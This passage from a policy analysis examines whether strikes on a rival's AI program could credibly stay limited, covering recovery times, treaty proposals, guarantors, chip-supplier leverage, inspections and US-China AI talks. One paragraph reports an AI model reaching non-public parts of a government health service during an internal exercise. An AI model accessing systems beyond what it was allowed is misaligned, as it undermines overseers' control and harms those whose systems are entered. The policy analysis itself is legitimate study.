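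Other measures of growth give similar results. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A program growing at that pace would replace the loss of half its computing power in less than eight months. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so even the loss of the biggest site would soon matter less. A war could slow this growth by scaring off investors, or speed it up if the government took over the spending. The calculation also leaves out better methods, which researchers would still know after an attack.

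The target could shorten the delay further by reassigning chips from other users. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories. Suppose a program used a third of its country's AI chips and lost half of them. The government could replace them by taking a quarter of the chips held by the country's other users. To prevent this, the attacker would have to destroy chips that served ordinary businesses and hospitals, and the attack would no longer look limited.

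If each attack halved the program's computing power and each recovery took nine months, keeping the program at or below its original size for three years would take about four attacks. An attacker that wanted "some years" of delay would therefore have to expect to strike again, whatever it said after the first attack. The alternative is to negotiate during the nine months. Hendrycks and colleagues have something like this in mind when they write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". But eight months of ceasefire with Iran produced no settlement.

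### When a kept promise still costs the target its lead

In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI. With a lead that small, a single attack could change which country is ahead.

Suppose the target is six months ahead of the attacker, its lead comes entirely from computing power, and both sides' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. The target then has 58 percent more computing power than the attacker. If a strike destroys half of it, the target has 21 percent less. Nine months later the target has regained what it lost, but the attacker has grown at the same rate, so the target still has 21 percent less. It has gone from six months ahead to three months behind, even though the attacker kept its promise never to strike again.

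Iran wasn't racing the United States to build a first bomb, so a year's delay only set its program back a year. In a race for superintelligence, the same delay could make the target lose, and the winner might dominate everyone else if Hendrycks and colleagues are right. A target that believes this could retaliate precisely because it expects the attacker to stop, since one strike may be all the attacker needs to win. Even if a guarantor enforced the limit perfectly, the delay it allowed could still be enough for the target to lose.

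Mazarr expects a slower transition, in which superintelligence emerges in many steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and no single moment gives one country control. If he is right, a few months' delay would matter much less. A target could then wait out a limited attack, but the attacker would also gain much less from it. The belief that a few months could be decisive therefore makes an attack seem worth the risk, but it also makes a limited attack hardest for the target to accept.

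There may be an exception if the attacker mainly fears that somebody will lose control of the technology. Such an attacker would want to slow everyone down, including itself. If it held its own program back for the same nine months, the target would keep its six-month lead. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI, and that sabotaging the United States while racing ahead would likely bring escalation. A matching slowdown would be better evidence of limited aims than any statement. But the attacker could resume its own work at any time, so somebody would have to check that it hadn't.

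The leading state could also try to remove the motive for an attack by promising not to use superintelligence to overthrow other governments. Delaney considers having that state build this rule into its AI models, along with a rule against building new models that lack it. He doubts that the United States would accept such strict limits on itself. Other promises would be hard to enforce once the leading state no longer had to fear international pressure.

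### What the attack damages

Two attacks that cause the same delay can carry very different risks of a wider war. The target has to judge the attacker's aims from the damage, and some of what an AI program needs is also essential to the rest of the country.

| What the attack damages | How lasting the loss might be | Why it might look like a wider war |
|---|---|---|
| Data center buildings | Until the target rebuilds or moves the work | A foreign power has struck the homeland, possibly killing civilians |
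| Electricity supply | Until the target repairs it | Homes, hospitals and military bases may lose power too |
| Chip production | Months or years | Factories may be in another country, such as Taiwan |
| Researchers | Permanent for those killed | Killing citizens resembles the start of a campaign against the country's leaders |
| Stored AI models | Short if good copies survive | The target may not know what else the attacker can reach |

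Damage to stored models seems the least warlike, since it need not kill anyone and developers can restore an earlier copy. But a target that finds one damaged model may stop trusting the others, especially if its armed forces use them. Hendrycks and colleagues also place model theft low on their ladder. Theft can erase a lead without destroying anything, and the attacker can't convince the target that it has kept no copy.

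Chip production is the most tempting target for causing a long delay. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, as Rendall and colleagues note, and its disputed status already raises fears of war between the United States and China. An attack there would immediately involve a third country, and the attacker would have trouble persuading anyone that AI was its only concern.

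The cyberattacks on the lower rungs can also lead to war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the American nuclear review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. And covert methods may not remain available. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, "a dangerously unstable situation". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental tasks as well as capable people.)

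Some strategists would rather make an attack pointless. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and defending AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, want rivals to leave their large data centers vulnerable. Dispersal should make an attack less likely, because a small one would achieve little. But any attack that still came would have to be larger, so the target would find it harder to believe that it was limited.

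### Finished or only paused

After a physical attack, outsiders could see some signs that the campaign was over, such as ships and bombers going home or the attacker taking its forces off alert. Satellites can pick up much of this. There may be no visible signs that a cyber campaign is over. The attacker would still spy on the program to find out how fast it was recovering, whether the campaign had ended or the attacker was waiting for the right moment to strike again.

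To help show that it had finished, the attacker could also tell the target how it had got into the damaged systems, so that the target could repair the weakness. It couldn't then use that weakness again, but this would be only partial evidence, because the attacker might know of other weaknesses.

The target would also learn little from the first quiet months. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the attacker has finished. An attacker that had only paused would have little reason to strike a crippled program, so it might have a 90 percent chance of staying quiet for the first nine months. Nine quiet months would therefore raise the target's belief that the attacker had finished from 50 to just 53 percent. Once the program was back to its old size, a paused attacker might have only a 20 percent chance of staying quiet for nine months, so another nine quiet months would raise the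 belief to 85 percent. These numbers are hypothetical, but the target would still have to rebuild before it could learn whether rebuilding was safe.

### What would count as a breach

An attacker that struck again after the program recovered could say it had kept its promise, because the new attack was also meant only to delay. The target would surely disagree. To prevent this dispute, the attacker would have to say in advance what the limit applied to.

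The attacker could promise to hit only certain sites. Everyone could check whether it kept this promise, but the target would probably rebuild somewhere else, and the promise would leave unclear whether the new sites were safe from attack. A promise to cause no more than nine months of delay would be almost impossible to judge, since nobody can measure how far the program would have got without the attack. The attacker could instead promise not to strike again unless the target began a recursion. This would give the target a way to avoid further strikes, but it would bring back the arguments about what counts as the start of a recursion and who can observe it.

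Covert sabotage would make any of these promises harder to police. Large AI training runs sometimes fail on their own, and a target that had recently been attacked would suspect the attacker each time and might retaliate for an accident. An attacker that had broken its promise could also claim that the damage was accidental.

The two sides would also have to decide whether spying was allowed. The attacker would want to keep watching the program, but Arnold notes that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead. Cutting off chip sales could prolong the delay without another attack, but the target would object much as Iran did to the American blockade during the 2026 ceasefire. If one of the attacker's allies attacked, it would be unclear whether the promise covered that ally too.

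A promise never to attack would be simpler, because any proven attack would break it, however small the damage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for this to be enough, but sees it as a start they could build on with other measures.

After an attack, the closest equivalent might be a promise not to strike again for a set period, such as a year. Both sides would know when it expired, and an attacker could more easily mean it than a promise to stop forever. But the target would also know when to expect the next attack, and could spend the year moving its program somewhere harder to hit. If the attacker saw construction begin, it would have a reason to strike before the year was over.

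## Who could guarantee a limit on strikes against an AI program

No government or international body has offered to guarantee that an attack on an AI program would only delay it. The closest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would allow such attacks but also limit them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence until developers can do it safely. The paper concedes that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

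### A treaty that would allow limited strikes

Under the draft, governments would ban the largest AI training runs, restrict some research, and monitor any group of chips that would have cost more than about $500,000 in 2025. A member with credible evidence that someone was breaking these rules to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", such as cyber sabotage, seizing chips or bombing AI hardware. It could act against any country, including non-members. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try milder steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

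The limits on these attacks go well beyond the partial assurance in MAIM. The attacker would have to publicly name the activities and sites it was attacking and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to change the target's government, take territory or resources, or pursue wider military aims. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended, or once the target had verifiably given up or destroyed its chips. Members would also promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules.

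Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that would review each attack and could call for sanctions if the attacker had gone too far. Its first members would be the United States and China. If one of them attacked a weaker state, the other would have a formal say in whether the attacker had respected the limits. But if one attacked the other, the council would consist of the attacker and its target. The proposal requires consensus for amendments and for some inspections. If a ruling on an attack needed consensus too, the attacker could block it.

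The draft also makes it easier to attack a suspected site than to inspect it. An attack needs no advance approval, while a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to such a site) needs the consensus of the council, so China could block an inspection of one of its own buildings. Inspectors would have regular access to declared data centers, but a secret one is more likely to prompt an attack.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, though a second attack followed in February 2026. They also cite Operation Desert Fox, the four-day bombing of Iraq in 1998 after Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors. The United States invaded Iraq less than five years later. Neither campaign had limits like those in the draft, so these cases don't prove that the limits would fail. Still, the draft would let an attacker attack again every year with a new statement and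 new conditions.

### How the candidates compare

The table shows, for each candidate, the answers to the three questions about knowledge, power and lasting will. These answers are judgements based on the earlier cases, because nobody has yet tried to guarantee a limit of this kind.

| Candidate | Does it know the attacker's plans? | Could it restrain a great power attacking a weaker state? | Could it restrain the United States or China attacking the other? | Would it still want to later? |
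|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Only what the attacker tells it | Only if the attacker wants a mandate | No, because both have vetoes | Only while its permanent members agree |
| The attacker's allies and suppliers | Often | Yes, if the attacker needs them | A little, mainly through chips | Doubtful, since many rely on the attacker for defense |
| The target's patron | Partly, through its spies and satellites | Yes, but at the risk of war | No patron is strong enough | As long as it values the target |
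| Neutral states | Rarely | Very little | Very little | Probably, if they can resist pressure |
| Technical inspectorate | No | It could only weaken the motive | It could only weaken the motive | Yes, while members pay for it and let it in |

### A great power against a weaker state

Suppose the United States or China bombs data centers in a smaller country and says it wants only to slow that country's AI program. The Security Council might restrain the attacker if both great powers feared the program, for example because they thought its builders would lose control of it. Neither would then veto a mandate, and each would have a reason to keep the other from using the attack to take over the country. They could give the mandate an end date, so that any extension would need the consent of both. But an attacker that expected a veto wouldn't ask for a mandate, and the United States didn't ask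 for one over Iran in 2026.

The UN's work on AI can't provide a guarantee that strikes on an AI program will stay limited. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it limited both to non-military matters, and neither can authorize or forbid force.

The attacker's allies may know its plans well, but it might not need their help to strike a few data centers. The American bombers that hit Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 flew from Missouri, and a cyberattack would not require an airfield. A longer campaign uses up ammunition and depends more on tanker aircraft and nearby bases. Allies would therefore gain leverage as the attacker began to exceed its limit, but they would have to be willing to use it against a partner already at war.

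A patron could threaten to fight for the target, with the dangers of the Cuban and 1973 crises. It may be safer to lend the target computing power. The target's researchers could work over the internet on chips in the patron's own data centers, which the attacker would be much more afraid to bomb. Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a patron could replace the lost capacity within weeks, the attacker would gain little from a second strike.

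This is an inference from how the technology works, and no patron is known to have offered it. It could also backfire badly, because an attacker that feared superintelligence might conclude that the patron had joined the project. The offer would be less provocative if it covered only ordinary services, such as the systems that hospitals and banks had lost, and if the patron let someone check how the target used the chips.

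### Chip suppliers as a brake

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). South Korean firms make much of the specialized memory used with those chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An attacker with a large AI industry of its own needs all of these suppliers.

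Cutting off chips could take away what an attacker hoped to gain in a race, though it couldn't physically stop an attack, which could be over before any shortage hurt. Suppose a second strike would set the target back nine months, and the suppliers would respond by sending the attacker no new chips for a year. If its computing power stood still for that year, the attacker would lose 12 months to gain nine. But if it thought the suppliers had only a 50 percent chance of acting, its expected loss would be six months, less than the nine it would gain, so it would still go ahead. To stop it, the chance would have to be above 75 percent for a one-year cutoff, or about 38 percent for a two-year cutoff. These figures are hypothetical, and they assume the attacker cares only about who is ahead.

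Even 38 percent looks optimistic for a guarantee against the United States. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are American allies that rely on the United States for much of their defense, and Taiwan needs American weapons to deter China. A Taiwanese government would risk its own survival if it cut off the United States to protect another country's data centers.

The United States and its partners already restrict China's access to advanced chips, which uses up much of the penalty they could threaten and leaves China with less to lose by breaking a promise to limit its strikes. AsiaOne reports that the best Nvidia chip China can buy under license is the H200, from the company's second tier, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while China develops its own. Washington could instead offer to relax the restrictions if China kept its promise, but American companies would then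 be helping a rival that had just attacked someone, and Congress would probably object.

### Neutral states with data centers to lose

In the 2026 war, Iran attacked data centers in countries that might otherwise have been useful neutrals. On 1 March, the second day of the war, its drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. DataCenterNews reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing services and affected some Amazon systems for more than 24 hours.

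The threats grew around the end of March, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards listed as targets 18 American firms with facilities in the region, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but local authorities denied it. TechSpot (2026) mentions a report that debris from an intercepted drone had slightly damaged the front of a building Oracle used. TechSpot describes this and the Amazon damage as the only reported harm to American firms since the list came out.

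On 3 April Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, threatened to strike Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal (2026) explains that the threat was conditional on the United States carrying out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire a few days later.

Iran, itself under attack, seems to have had both military and economic reasons for targeting commercial data centers in third countries. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* cites a *WIRED* report that Iran made its threats because of AI's role in choosing military targets in Iran. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the Amazon strikes were meant to make investors and governments hesitate over the Emirates' AI plans, but failed to do so. By March the list of threatened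 technology sites had grown to 29, including some in Qatar, which was mediating between Iran and the United States two months later.

Data centers give a neutral state a strong interest in keeping a war limited, but they also make that state easier to threaten. Gulf states need American permission to import the best chips, so Washington could pressure a Gulf mediator by withholding it. Singapore, another plausible host for talks, also has a large data center industry. Switzerland is less exposed to such threats, but it has less to offer beyond its embassies and meeting rooms.

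Besides carrying messages, a neutral country might be able to hold the attacker's chips as a deposit on a promise to stop, and switch them off if the attacker broke that promise. Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for a treaty, in which important AI infrastructure would move to third countries, where it could be confiscated or destroyed if its owner left the treaty. With chips as a deposit, the United States would have something to forfeit if it broke its promise, which it did not have under the Algiers deal of 1981. The arrangement would suit a promise not to strike again for a year, since the host would know when to return the chips.

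The deposit could be large. According to TechSpot, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus alone could hold roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips. But a great power would keep its most important work at home, and the host might give in to pressure, as Qatar did over Iran's money in 2023. Chips valuable enough to restrain the attacker would also be worth bombing for someone else.

### The United States and China facing each other

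Neither country has a protector, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. Each also has nuclear weapons and hackers, so its best protection against another strike is probably its own ability to retaliate. A third party could add little force but might help prevent a misunderstanding.

So far the United States and China are trying to manage without a third-party guarantor. In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding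 between our two systems".

The channel is for warning the other government about serious incidents involving one's own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports, for example, that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. If a model did the same to a Chinese military network, a quick explanation could matter a great deal. But a government that had deliberately sabotaged its rival could use the same channel to call it an accident. An explanation would be more believable if it came with technical records the other side could check.

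As of 17 November, the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that doubts about intent, access and verification will complicate the talks.

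After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would stop an AI system from ordering a strike on a data center, but a president could still order one. None of the terms announced so far limits attacks on AI programs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

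Switzerland or Singapore could relay messages if the two governments stopped responding to each other, but neither country would add much while the governments were still talking.

### What inspectors could do

An inspectorate can give the attacker less reason to strike again by showing that the target isn't rebuilding the part of its program that the attacker fears, but it can't read the attacker's plans or punish the attacker. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that states may be unable to agree on limits unless they can check each other's compliance.

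Much of the inspection work would be simple. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips, look for tampering and audit security. Under the draft treaty, they could also rerun some of a data center's declared work to check that the results match. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, proposing to put American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and computing records. This relies on people instead of new monitoring technology, so governments could start as soon as they wanted to.

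The two situations probably call for different inspectors. The United States and China would each want to rely on their own experts. A weaker state would have good reason to prefer an international body, because a possible attacker's inspectors could also scout for an attack. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reviewed past treaties and found promises not to interfere with another state's satellites and other monitoring only in agreements between two countries. Treaties with many members offer more precedent for an international inspectorate.

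Under the draft treaty, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so a small country that let inspectors in to protect itself could be showing its attacker exactly where its chips are. The inspectorate could instead publish only whether the country had complied, but a suspicious attacker would be less convinced by that than by the full results.

Inspection will also get harder. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether developers are training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to a summary of their letter by the think tank IFP, they believe the companies are close to fully automating that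 research. If the employees are right, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models do as well as look for new ones.

Inspectors would also have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, two chips could do what 16 do now. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips, but banned research would be harder to detect than a data center.

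### The strongest package available

No candidate passes all three tests, but several together could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The package sketched below is based on the earlier cases and proposals, and no government has put it forward.

| Part | What governments would arrange before any attack | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate that expires | Authority to hit named sites for 30 days, with a new vote to continue | The attacker would need consent to go on |
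| A supplier cutoff | Laws that end shipments of chips and ammunition, and the use of bases, if attacks continue after 30 days | Suppliers would have to act to keep helping the attacker |
| Inspection | A year of checks on the target's remaining and rebuilt data centers | The attacker would have less reason to return |
| A channel | A direct line, with a neutral embassy as backup, for sending the list of sites and the end date | The target could compare the promise with the damage |

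The idea behind the supplier laws comes from the sanctions snapback in resolution 2231, which took effect unless someone stopped it. A government that would never dare to order a cutoff of supplies to a great power might still be able to let one happen automatically under an existing law.

Inspections and penalties work better together. Suppose, for example, that the attacker's gain from going further is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the expected penalty from suppliers is 25. The attacker would then keep to the limit 25 percent of the time. If inspections halved the possible gain, that would rise to 50 percent. Inspections alone would achieve nothing in this example, because the attacker would go further for even a small gain.

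Much less of the package would be available between the United States and China. There would be no mandate, and few suppliers would dare to act. Inspection and the channel would remain, backed by each side's ability to retaliate.

### How it would fail

The attacker might refuse to take part. A government that thought a rival was months from superintelligence would be reluctant to accept a 30-day limit, and a permanent member of the Security Council could attack without a mandate. An attacker that did accept the limit might try to do as much damage as possible before the 30 days ended, including to sites it would otherwise have left alone.

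The supplier laws would be hard to apply to covert sabotage. Somebody would have to decide that an attack had happened and who was responsible, and suppliers that wanted to avoid a quarrel could wait a long time for proof. They could also repeal the laws or grant the attacker a waiver.

The four parts could all fail for the same reason. If inspectors reported that the target was secretly racing ahead, for example, the attacker would want to go further, the suppliers might agree with it, and the Security Council might extend the mandate. If each part had an independent 30 percent chance of restraining the attacker, at least one would work 76 percent of the time. If the parts always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 30 percent. The real figure would lie between the two, and probably nearer 30 percent in the crisis that people worry about most.

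### The case for having it anyway

Even a package that couldn't stop a determined attacker could help a limited one show that it meant to stop. A limited attacker would lose little by naming the sites it planned to strike and accepting an end date, while one with larger aims would find both inconvenient. Suppose the target thinks there is an even chance that the attack is limited, and that 80 percent of limited attackers would accept the terms but only 30 percent of the others would. Acceptance would raise the target's estimate that the attack is limited to 73 percent, and refusal would lower it to 22 percent. This assumes the governments had agreed on the terms beforehand, because the target could more easily dismiss an offer as a trick if it was devised after the bombing.

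Most parts of such a guarantee would be useful even if nobody ever attacked. A communication channel can help with accidents, and inspections could slow a race that both sides would rather avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals are unlikely to accept voluntary halts without a robust way to detect and stop violations. The same inspectors could help detect violations of a wider agreement.

The most serious objection is that making limited strikes safer could make them more common. If the package halved the chance that a strike would grow into a war, but governments then struck twice as often, there would be just as many wars. This objection applies most to the supplier cutoff and the expiring mandate, because they take effect only after an attack has begun. It applies less to inspection, which might remove the reason for the first strike. Washington and Beijing could also start work on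 inspection now, and IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.
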